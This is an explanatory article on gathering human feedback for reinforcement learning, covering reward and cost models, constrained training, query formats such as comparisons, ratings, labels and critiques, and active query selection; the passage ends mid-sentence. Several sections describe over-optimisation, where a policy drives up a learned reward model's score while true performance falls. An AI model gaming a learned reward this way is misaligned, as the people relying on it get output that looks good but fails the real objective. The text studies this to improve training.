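# Collecting human feedback efficiently in reinforcement learning, and how it affects safety

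## How an agent learns from human answers, and what counts as unsafe

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The agent (the program in training) acts in an environment, receives a score for the result of each action, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever brings higher scores. Normally a designer writes the scoring rule, called the reward function, before training starts, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead judge samples of the agent's behaviour, and a second program learns from their judgments how to assign the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method, which ChatGPT later made famous, to two 2011 papers that proposed it independently.

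People answer slowly, and a training run produces far more behaviour than anyone could watch, so the designer can ask about only a small sample. Which behaviour they ask about, and how and when they ask, affects how well the agent does its job and how often it does something dangerous during training.

### From comparisons to a reward

For example, a robot might have to carry medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward while keeping out of certain areas, such as the corridor outside the operating theatres. At each time step, the robot is in some state (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action (a motor command). Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. One delivery attempt is an episode. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory, and a contiguous piece of a trajectory is a segment.

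Suppose the robot earns 10 points on reaching the ward, minus 0.1 for each step of the trip, and nothing if it never arrives. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, so a 30-step trip has a return of 7. (Most papers multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum.) The goal of training is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J_r(\pi)$, its average return over many episodes.

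That reward function is easy to write, but it leaves out most of what the hospital staff care about, such as not cutting in front of a trolley and not hovering behind a patient on crutches. An agent that trains on an incomplete reward will often find behaviour that scores well but nobody wanted.

The usual remedy comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An evaluator, meaning whoever answers the questions, watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare. Each such question is a query. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to every state and action, and its numbers have to explain the evaluator's picks. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over clip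 A to get $S_A$, do the same for clip B, and the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_A-S_B)}}.$$

Suppose the rewards total 1.5 for a clip where the robot waits for a trolley and 0.5 for a clip where it squeezes past. The predicted probability of a vote for waiting is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Totals of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. Elo ratings in chess also predict results from the difference between two players' ratings.

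The network is trained to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The loss for one answer is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. If the evaluator picks waiting, the loss is 0.31 and the two totals move slightly further apart. If the evaluator picks squeezing past, the loss is 1.31 and the totals move toward each other, with an adjustment almost three times as large. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95, which limits the damage from one careless click.

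An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its performance on the true objective falls.

### Safety as a limit

A comparison between two clips records which one the evaluator prefers, but not whether either is safe enough to accept. Suppose the robot spends one step in the forbidden corridor in clip A and three in clip B, so the evaluator picks A. The reward model correctly learns that A is better, but not that A is also unacceptable.

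One fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each step in the forbidden area. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut of 10 steps, 6 of them in the forbidden area, or a detour of 30 steps, on average 1 of them just inside its edge. Without a penalty, the shortcut has a return of 9 and the detour 7. With a penalty of 0.3 per forbidden step, the shortcut still has the higher return, 7.2 compared with 6.7. At 0.5, the detour is better, with 6.5 compared with 6.0. At 8, the detour's return falls to −1, and the best policy is to stay in the pharmacy.

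Here a little arithmetic finds a workable penalty. With a neural network in a complicated building, the designer finds out after training. This is the main complaint that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bring against penalties: no calculation leads from the level of safety someone wants to the penalty that produces it. They argue for a different formalism, the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up of states, actions and rewards above.) It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which for the robot is 1 in a forbidden area and 0 elsewhere, and a threshold $d$. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode, the problem is

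$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A designer with several kinds of hazard can give each its own cost function and threshold.

The common way to solve this is the Lagrangian penalty method. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments for this kind of problem, explains it with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Instead of fixing the fine, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. In symbols, following *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fine is a multiplier $\lambda$ and the problem becomes

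$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \bigl(J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

If the robot's limit is 2 forbidden steps per trip, the shortcut scores $9 - 4\lambda$ and the detour scores $7 + \lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 0.4$. Training starts with $\lambda = 0$, so the robot takes the shortcut. The shortcut has 6 forbidden steps, which is over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.4, the robot switches to the detour. The detour has only 1 forbidden step, so $\lambda$ falls until the robot returns to the shortcut. *CSPO* (2026) describes the same overshooting and oscillation in standard Lagrangian updates. The robot can therefore break the limit repeatedly during training before it learns a policy that respects it.

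The best policy in this example takes the detour on four trips out of five and the shortcut on the fifth. Its average cost is exactly 2 and its return is 7.4. It satisfies the constraint because the threshold limits only the average cost, even though one trip in five still goes six steps through the surgeons' corridor. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, which cap the probability of a very high-cost episode, the average cost over the worst episodes, or the expected cost in every state.

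All this assumes that somebody can write $c$ down. If nobody can, a cost model replaces it. This is a function fitted to human answers that predicts whether, or how much, a piece of behaviour is unsafe. Yes-or-no questions about single trajectories suit it well. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the probability of the answer "safe" can follow the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the safety threshold replacing the second total. The answers then show where a trajectory stands relative to the threshold, which comparisons between trajectories do not.

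Ray and colleagues conjecture that a specification is easier to learn when the "do"s and "don't"s are learned as two separate functions, and that the "don't"s should carry over between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) give some evidence for this in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. They learned a cost model while training a simple wheeled-style robot, froze it, and used it to train a four-legged robot on the same task. In one of the two environments they tried, the four-legged robot broke the safety rule on 0.18% of steps, against 0.63% for one trained on the true cost, but its return was also lower, at 2.00 against 2.69. Each figure averages three seeds (independent training runs, each with its own random numbers). The cost model still worked with a different robot, but the task and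 the hazards stayed the same, so this is a weaker test than the conjecture needs.

Ray and colleagues also address an objection in principle to constraints, which is that a mistake in the cost function is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward, so constraints just move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They reply that any technique for learning rewards from people can learn costs too. That seems right, but the constraints then depend on the quality of people's answers.

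### Three ways to count unsafe behaviour

A claim that some method is "safer" can refer to at least three different counts.

Most papers report violations by the finished policy. After training, the experimenter freezes the policy, runs it for some fresh episodes, and counts the violations. Where no violation is acceptable, Chirra and colleagues use a violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the length of the episode. Where the threshold is above zero, they compare the average cost with the threshold. In one of their navigation tasks the threshold is 40, so a policy with an average cost of 35.08 counts as safe.

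Two training schemes can produce equally safe robots but differ in how many violations occur during training. For example, the finished robots from both schemes might spend 0.1% of their steps in forbidden areas, even if one robot spent 2% of its million training steps there and the other 0.4%, or 20,000 unsafe steps against 4,000. Testing only the finished policies would not reveal this difference. The extra violations are harmless in a simulator, but they are most of what matters when a robot trains in a working hospital. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, alongside the final return and final cost.

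Chen and colleagues measured how large the difference can get. They ran a method from the Lagrangian family on a small artificial problem with three safety constraints, and between 66.6% and 68.9% of the intermediate policies broke at least one constraint, depending on how noisy the answers were. On a language model the figure was 43.5%. These are shares of policies, not steps, so they aren't comparable with the robot's 2%. They also don't show how large each breach was. In the artificial problem, the worst shortfall was 0.179 on a threshold of 3, or about 6%.

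An agent may also behave unsafely only so that an evaluator can judge the behaviour. For example, the simplest way to find out whether people mind the robot using the corridor by the stairs is to send it there and show someone the video. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general dilemma of whether the agent should visit states that currently look good or states that may be bad but would give the reward model more information. Some algorithms create this problem by design, including those Chen and colleagues study, which change the policy's parameters slightly at random, run the altered policy, and ask evaluators whether the result is better or worse. The altered policies never become the trained policy, but they still act in the world or write text that a person has to read.

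A cost rate over all of the agent's experience would include these episodes, but a learning curve that plots only the successive trained policies leaves them out. A scheme can therefore appear safe on such a curve if all its dangerous moments happened while it was gathering answers. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "safe exploration" for algorithms in which every policy that runs to collect data, including altered ones, stays within the limits.

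### Scarce answers and simulated evaluators

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query. The team used 700 human-answered queries for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The team estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

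That is manageable for one robot, but research requires many repetitions. Comparing four schemes on ten seeds each, at 5 hours a run, takes 200 hours of someone watching clips. Some methods require much more. In the language-model experiment of Chen and colleagues, the batch sizes imply roughly 157 million separate judgments for a full run of 300 rounds. At 4 seconds each, these would take one person about twenty years of nonstop work.

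Most experiments in this field use a simulated evaluator instead of people. This is a program that answers queries using a reward or cost function known to the experimenter but not to the agent. Chirra and colleagues wrote a script that reads the environment's true cost. Chen and colleagues took the scores of two existing language-model judges and added noise according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A simulated evaluator is cheap and makes an experiment repeatable, and the experimenter can measure the trained policy against the known function.

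Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with simulated ones. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated answers to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well or slightly worse, and often matched simulated feedback that used 40% fewer labels. Human answers trained a four-legged robot better than simulated ones did, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On the game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The comparison is rough because the human results come from single runs, while the simulated results average three to five.

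Simulated answers are a greater concern for safety questions, because a script that reads the true cost never misses a violation, while a tired person watching from a bad camera angle will. Chirra and colleagues list the lack of real human subjects among the limitations of their work. Testing is also somewhat circular when a program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to generate answers for an algorithm that assumes the formula holds. B-Pref, a benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues discuss, is meant to make simulated answers more realistic by building in some human irrationality.

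With a fixed query budget, meaning a cap on the number of queries or on human time, the designer has four decisions to make. The first is the form of the question, such as a comparison, a yes or no, or a rating. The second is which of the agent's thousands of trajectories to show. The third is when to ask. The designer can ask everything in a single batch before the policy trains on the answers (a one-shot scheme), or spread the queries over several rounds and choose each round based on earlier answers or the newly trained policy (an iterative scheme). The fourth is how to judge the result, which needs care because measurements can be very uncertain. For one method on one task, Chirra and colleagues report a violation rate of 6.2% with a standard error of 6.18.

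## Choosing the form of the question

An evaluator watching the hospital robot can mark a single movement as unsafe, pick the better of two clips, score a clip out of ten, steer the robot somewhere else, or type a comment. Comparisons are by far the most common. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and noted that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from comparisons alone. Comparisons are easy to explain and people agree on them fairly well, but they are poor at revealing whether a behavior is dangerous.

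### Safe-or-unsafe labels

The simplest query shows one action in one state, and the evaluator labels it "safe" or "unsafe". Because the label applies to exactly that step, a cost model can train on it directly. However, most steps are safe, and a predictable answer gives the model very little information.

Information theory puts a number on this. If the answer is "unsafe" with probability $p$, it carries on average

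$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If 2% of the robot's steps are unsafe, a label on a random step carries 0.113 + 0.029, or about 0.14 bits. The evaluator clicks "safe" 49 times out of 50.

Suppose the evaluator watches a segment of 34 steps and answers "unsafe" if any step was unsafe. If each step is independently safe with probability 0.98, all 34 are safe with probability $0.98^{34}$, or about 0.50. The answer therefore gives nearly one bit of information, about seven times as much as the label on one step.

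A single label for the whole segment, however, doesn't tell the learner which step was at fault. Separate labels on all 34 steps would carry 34 × 0.14, or 4.8 bits, and the segment label provides only one of those bits. A "safe" label leaves nothing more to learn about the segment, but after an "unsafe" label, identifying the faulty steps would take another 7.7 bits on average. A cost model has to recover the missing information by comparing many segments that share some steps but not others.

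The best segment length depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. A robot that enters the forbidden corridor usually stays there for a while. If violations come in runs of 10 steps, 2% of steps can still be unsafe, but a new run starts only once in 500 steps. A 34-step segment then contains a violation about 8% of the time, and its label carries 0.41 bits. To have a 50% chance of containing a violation, the segment would need to be roughly 340 steps long, and the evaluator would spend ten times as long watching it. The best length also grows as the policy gets safer. If steps are independent and 0.2% of them are violations, it is about 346 steps.

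A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how severe a mistake is. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore treat every action that the evaluator disapproves of as severe, so their robot learns the same penalty for knocking a vase onto a carpet as for smashing one on a hard floor. They also define an annotated version, in which the evaluator adds "mild" or "severe", though this takes some extra effort.

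### Comparisons and ratings

A comparison tells the learner only which of two clips is better. This is at most one bit of information, and the evaluator has to watch both clips to provide it. For safety, the larger problem is that the better clip may still be unacceptable, as in the forbidden corridor. In Anand and Saisubramanian's ranking format, the evaluator picks the safer of two actions, or either one if they are equally safe. The program then labels the chosen action acceptable and the other unacceptable. If only 2% of actions were unsafe, both actions in a random pair would be safe 96% of the time, and each of those answers would label a safe action unacceptable.

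A rating is a number given to a single clip, for example from 1 to 10. If all ten scores were equally likely, each rating would carry 3.3 bits of information. Scores also have an absolute meaning, so a designer can decide that anything below 4 is unacceptable. The reward model is trained to make its total reward for the clip match the score. This requires all evaluators to mean the same thing by a 7, and they often don't.

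*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferences with ratings by having the same people judge the same things in both formats. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. On a five-point scale, the average score ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous. Some experts gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and others in up to 81%.

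The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. All five gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs, against 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues inferred answers to the same pairs from the ratings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Some of the gap may be due to familiarity with the paintings, because the experts always rated them first and compared them at least two days later.

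However, the comparisons took 108 hours of expert time and the ratings took 7. One expert's comparisons, about 7 hours of work, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's ranking. Three experts' ratings, less than an hour and a half in total, reached 0.910. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured against the full panel's ranking in its own format. Still, a designer with a fixed number of hours might do better with ratings from several people than with comparisons from one.

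Zhao and colleagues recommend using both comparisons and ratings. They take the order of the paintings from the comparisons and fix the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. This should also work for safety. A few clips that everyone labels as just acceptable would mark the threshold in a ranking.

People also disagree with themselves when asked the same question again. Zhao and colleagues included repeated pairs, and the experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

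Because of this inconsistency, each answer carries much less than one bit. Suppose each answer is wrong independently with probability $e$. Two answers then match with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which is 0.68 when $e$ is 0.2. If both options are equally likely to be right, an answer that is wrong 20% of the time carries $1 - H(0.2)$, or 0.28 bits. The same calculation gives 0.38 bits for the strong preferences and 0.13 for the slight ones. These are rough figures from ten people, some of whom may simply have changed their minds, but they suggest that a slight preference carries about a third as much information as a strong one.

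*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 95% average agreement between people on which caption fitted its image better. Many of the comparisons were between captions far apart in quality, such as one rated 1 and another rated 4. So a consistency figure for comparisons means little unless we know how close in quality the compared items were.

Each person's ratings seem to be fairly stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and later rated the same texts again in reverse order. Their answers moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Two different people were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of cases. This fits what happened to the painting experts, since each person has a steady scale but the scales differ. A designer can partly correct for these differences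 by having everyone rate some of the same clips.

Another remedy is to average over more people, which is expensive. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's preference ratings for text and audio, and found that moderate reliability takes at least three to four raters per item. With about nine raters, reliability was good for audio and nearly good for text. The paper also notes that people tend to favour the audio clip they heard last. A two-way choice can't be adjusted for this afterwards, so the paper recommends rating audio on a continuous scale.

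### Corrections, demonstrations and stops

In a correction, the evaluator watches the robot and steps in with a better action. In a demonstration, the evaluator performs the task, or one step of it, from the start. Both give the robot an example of good behaviour, which it can treat as better than the alternatives.

Corrections and demonstrations both fail when there is more than one good way to act. After a correction, Anand and Saisubramanian's program labels every other action in that state as unacceptable. After a demonstration, it labels the robot's own action as unacceptable if it differs from the one demonstrated. If the robot could safely pass a trolley on either side and the evaluator shows it passing on the left, the robot learns that passing on the right is dangerous. Both formats also require an evaluator who can do the task, and they take more effort than a click.

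An emergency stop is less work for the evaluator, who only has to halt the robot. The learner then treats standing still as better than what the robot was about to do.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops at equal numbers of queries. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and the learner has to find the weights $w$. Let $\Phi(\xi)$ be the discounted total of the features over a trajectory $\xi$. If the evaluator prefers $\xi^+$ to $\xi^-$, and makes no mistakes, then

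$$w \cdot \bigl(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

A comparison, a correction or a stop rules out every weight vector on the wrong side of one plane. A demonstration gives many such planes, because at each state along the way the demonstrated action has to be at least as good as every alternative.

With five queries in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights and stops left the largest. By 15 to 20 queries, comparisons did about as well as demonstrations, while corrections and stops still left a wide range. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons narrow the weights the most when queries are unlimited. A demonstration only establishes that the best trajectory beats the others, whereas a comparison can also rank two bad trajectories. A stop compares a trajectory with a halted version of itself, so it gives no information about features the robot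 never encountered.

The ranking changed when Larian and colleagues used a world with lava, where a step on lava has a weight of −8 and a step beside it −2. When the program chose queries at random, emergency stops trained better policies for new layouts than comparisons did. Evaluators stop the robot just before it enters the lava, but two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so most comparisons were wasted. As with the 0.14-bit label, a question about ordinary behaviour seldom concerns the hazard.

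When an algorithm instead picked the layouts and queries that would add the most new cuts, all four formats reached near-zero regret (the return lost relative to the best policy). Choosing the right queries therefore mattered more than choosing the format. But the algorithm requires a teacher who already knows the true weights, and the simulated answers contained no errors, so real evaluators would probably not reach regret this low.

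Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a larger study on simulated robots and driving tasks. They tested six formats in ten environments, with 10,000 simulated answers per format and five random seeds. Four of the formats were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, in which the evaluator scores a whole group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. Other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The two kinds of description generally did best, although demonstrations did better on a swimming robot. Errors in the answers damaged reward models trained on ratings and comparisons more than those trained on descriptions.

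Descriptions succeeded with a simulated evaluator, but that success is hard to repeat with people. The simulated evaluator gave the average true reward of each cluster, whereas a person would have to look at a cluster of joint angles and motor commands and give it a sensible number. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such answers in the real world is difficult.

They also found that a reward model's accuracy was a bad guide to its usefulness. On a simulated humanoid, reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward still trained agents to near-expert level, while on a four-legged robot, models that correlated well trained mediocre agents. Designers therefore have to train policies with each format and compare them, rather than choose the format whose reward model predicts best on held-out data.

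In both of these experiments, different types of query take different amounts of time. If a demonstration takes two minutes and a comparison takes four seconds, five demonstrations take as long as 150 comparisons. On Larian and colleagues' curves, comparisons needed only 15 to 20 queries to catch up.

### Written comments

A comment can indicate both what was wrong and which way to change it. The difficulty is turning it into a reward.

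Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this for a robot arm in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. They first collect pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing the difference, such as "move faster". Two neural networks turn trajectories and sentences into vectors in the same space. Training aligns each sentence's vector $\psi$ with the difference between its two trajectories' vectors, $\phi_B - \phi_A$.

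Later a user watches a single trajectory and types "move farther from the stove". The program adds the sentence's vector $\psi$ to the trajectory's vector $\phi$, and the sum $\phi + \psi$ represents an imaginary trajectory that is farther from the stove. The program then trains the reward model, with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, to score the imaginary trajectory above the actual one. It also uses what the user didn't type. Someone who mentions the stove presumably cares more about it than about speed, so the imaginary trajectory should also score above the ones that other comments would have produced.

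Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan, giving 20 comments in one session and 20 comparisons in another. Comments took 11.3% less time per query, even though people had to type them, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Averaged across the survey questions, people scored the method 23.9% higher with comments. They also rated the resulting behaviour more highly over the course of the session with comments, and that difference was statistically significant. Comparisons still seemed more convenient, as eight of the ten people found them convenient and six found comments convenient.

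The time saved is small, so most of the advantage must come from the extra information in each answer. In a further study with ten people, Hirota and colleagues chose the trajectories to maximise the expected information from the comment. Ratings were slightly higher than with random choice, but the difference was not significant. The set had only 32 trajectories and users saw 20 of them, so users had to see many of the same ones with either method.

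The pretraining is the weak point for safety. Its sentences came from a short list of features chosen in advance: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. A comment about an unlisted hazard would have no reliable meaning in the vector space. Hirota and colleagues also mention remarks such as "Be careful around that stove", which give no direction to move in. Even with familiar features, the networks got the direction of change wrong in 15% to 17% of test cases in simulation.

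Language models avoid the translation problem because they can already read comments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how much a model can learn from a small number of expert comments when the task has no right answer. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and, in a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it out of 100.

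Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton call this improvement the performance gap and ask how much of it can be recovered with fewer expert judgments. In the schemes they use for this, a copy of the small model acts as the grader, and the expert only teaches the grader. The program trains the policy against the grader for a while, collects expert judgments on the policy's latest writing, updates the grader and repeats.

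| How the grader learned | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving in expert judgments | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving in expert judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, only the expert's instructions | 8% | used only to decide when to stop | 39% | used only to decide when to stop |
| A written marking guide in its prompt | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
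| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller batches | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, larger batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | smaller than with small batches |

The marking guide for stories used about 3,000 judgments, which implies that direct training used roughly 150,000. Per thousand judgments, direct training therefore recovered about 0.7% of the gap, the marking guide 12%, the smaller fine-tuning batches 11% and the larger ones 2%. Raising recovery from 80% to 100% took about 40,000 more judgments. For the plans, the marking guide did no better than an untaught grader. Much of the budget for the marking guides went on choosing between versions and checking for over-optimisation, and little on teaching.

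The grader seems to learn from the expert's written reasons and hardly at all from the scores. Ye and Benton trained one grader for stories on the expert's scores alone, with as many judgments as in the larger batches, and in every round the policy over-optimised against it within 200 training steps. The grader trained on full critiques was much more resistant to this, and went 800 steps between updates. Critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with scores, and recovered about 80% of the gap from the smaller batches.

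The scores-only grader produced its number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment before scoring. Some of their robustness may come from that extra reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the feedback they received. The expert was also a model, for which writing a page of criticism takes little more time than giving a number. A human expert might need twenty minutes for the critique and two for the score, so each critique would have to be as useful as ten scores to justify the time.

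Asking in rounds helped with fine-tuning. Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing policy from scratch with graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. With marking guides, almost all the improvement came in the first round.

Ye and Benton tried random examples, examples on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and examples on which it disagreed most with the expert. The resulting prompts matched the expert about equally well, and agreement with the expert varied more between two prompts written from the same examples than between selection methods. This test covered only the prompting schemes, which can take in just 5 to 10 examples at a time, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning.

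Each method was run with only one or two seeds. Ye and Benton report that differences between runs were small compared with differences between methods, which is plausible for the difference between 35% and 100%. Their report is less reassuring about when over-optimisation starts, because that varied considerably between runs with the same data.

### Changing the format during training

Since each format has weaknesses, a program could switch between them. Anand and Saisubramanian's adaptive feedback selection does this for a robot that has a model of its task but not of its side effects. Each action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, with a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 respectively. For each format $f$, the program has estimates of the probability $\psi(f)$ that the person will answer and the time or effort $C(f)$ it requires. Each round has five steps.

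1. Sort the states into clusters by features such as carpet or the presence of a vase, because side effects tend to go with particular features.
2. Give each cluster a weight according to how wrong the earlier predictions there turned out to be.
3. Draw the states to ask about, called critical states, with more from the heavier clusters and at least one from each.
4. Choose one format for all of them.
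5. Ask, add any answers to the data, and retrain a classifier that predicts the severity of every action.

The weight in step 2 comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how far the answers $p$ are from the predictions $q$. Suppose the classifier predicted that all four actions in a state were safe, and the person then marks one as severe. The predicted shares of none, mild and severe are (1, 0, 0) and the observed shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25). States like this one get more queries in the next round. (Strictly, the divergence here is infinite, because the predicted share of "severe" is zero. A working program has to replace zeros with small numbers.)

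In step 4 the program picks the format with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}},$$

where $t$ is the number of the round, $n_f$ is how often the person has answered in that format and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $V_f$ is the divergence that remained after the classifier trained on the last answers in that format. Anand and Saisubramanian call it the information gain, but a small value is the good one, which is why it is in the denominator.

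Suppose approvals have an answer probability of 0.9, a cost of 1 and a remaining divergence of 0.5, so the first term is 1.8. For corrections, the values are 0.6, 3 and 0.1, so the first term is 2.0. Based on this term, the program would choose corrections, although their cost is three times as high and the person answers less often. The second term raises the score of formats that the program has rarely used. However, answers that only confirm the classifier's predictions also leave a small divergence, so the formula can give a high score to a format from which the classifier learns nothing new.

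The program stops when the budget runs out or when the divergence over all states falls below a threshold. The robot then plans a new policy with the learned penalties included in its reward.

The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), tested the method in three simulated tasks. The method's penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included always using the least demanding format and always using the one the person was most likely to answer. Then 30 people trained a real robot arm to deliver a toy and a box past fragile objects. Each person used four schemes, in varying order, and afterwards the arm carried out what it had learned.

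Adaptive selection, which chooses both the states and the format of the question, had an average penalty of 3.83, with a standard error of 1.21. Removing either choice roughly tripled the penalty, to 11.55 when the program drew the states at random and to 10.50 when it always asked for demonstrations. The study tested no other fixed format, so a different one might have done better. An earlier method, which picks the format from an estimate of how rationally the person answers, had a penalty of 5.00. That is about one standard error above 3.83, too little to show that adaptive selection is safer.

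The evidence on effort is also mixed. On a seven-point workload scale, people rated approvals at 2.11 and demonstrations at 2.62, the only significant difference between formats. Adaptive selection overall scored 2.34, compared with 2.64 for the earlier method and 2.56 for demonstrations only, but neither difference was significant. However, participants found the robot significantly more competent with adaptive selection than with random states or demonstrations only.

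### Which format for which purpose

Safe-or-unsafe labels are the natural choice for training a cost model, because they show which side of the safety threshold a behaviour falls on. Labels on single steps work best once the designer has some idea where the hazards are and can ask about steps that are about equally likely to be safe or unsafe, since each answer then gives about one bit of information. Before that, labels on segments are more efficient. Segments should be long enough that about half are labelled unsafe, but short enough for the evaluator to notice a brief violation.

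Comparisons work well for training a reward model because people agree on them more than on ratings, and with enough queries they can rank all kinds of behaviour. The designer should avoid pairs so close that people change their minds about them. Ratings are better when time is short and several people can rate the same clips. Even when comparisons are the main method, a few ratings help by giving them an absolute scale.

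Demonstrations are worth the effort at the start, when the learner knows almost nothing and someone can perform the task. Corrections and emergency stops make more sense when a person is already supervising the robot, because they take little extra effort and tend to come at the dangerous moments. For language models, written critiques are the best use of an expert's limited time, provided writing one doesn't take many times longer than giving a score.

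A robot with both a task and a safety limit will usually need two feedback formats, such as comparisons for the reward function and labels for the cost function. It is less clear how to divide people's time between them, because none of these experiments measured how many safety violations each format prevents per hour.

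## Choosing which behaviour to show

The designer has to decide which behaviour to ask about, whatever form the question takes. A thousand clips make 499,500 different pairs, and people can judge only a tiny fraction of them. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let each program they tested make 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs.

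The simplest rule is to pick pairs of behaviours at random. This takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, so it is the baseline for judging other rules. Most alternatives, called active selection, choose queries whose answers the reward model can't yet predict. Some need far fewer queries than random selection, while others do no better.

### Uncertain answers and informative answers

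An active rule needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. One option is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same answers but starting from different random weights. The models' predictions are similar where the answers collected so far are enough to determine the reward, and differ elsewhere.

For a candidate pair of clips, let $p_m$ be model $m$'s predicted probability that the evaluator picks the first clip, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all the models. With $H$ for the entropy formula from the previous section, the program can score the pair in three ways:

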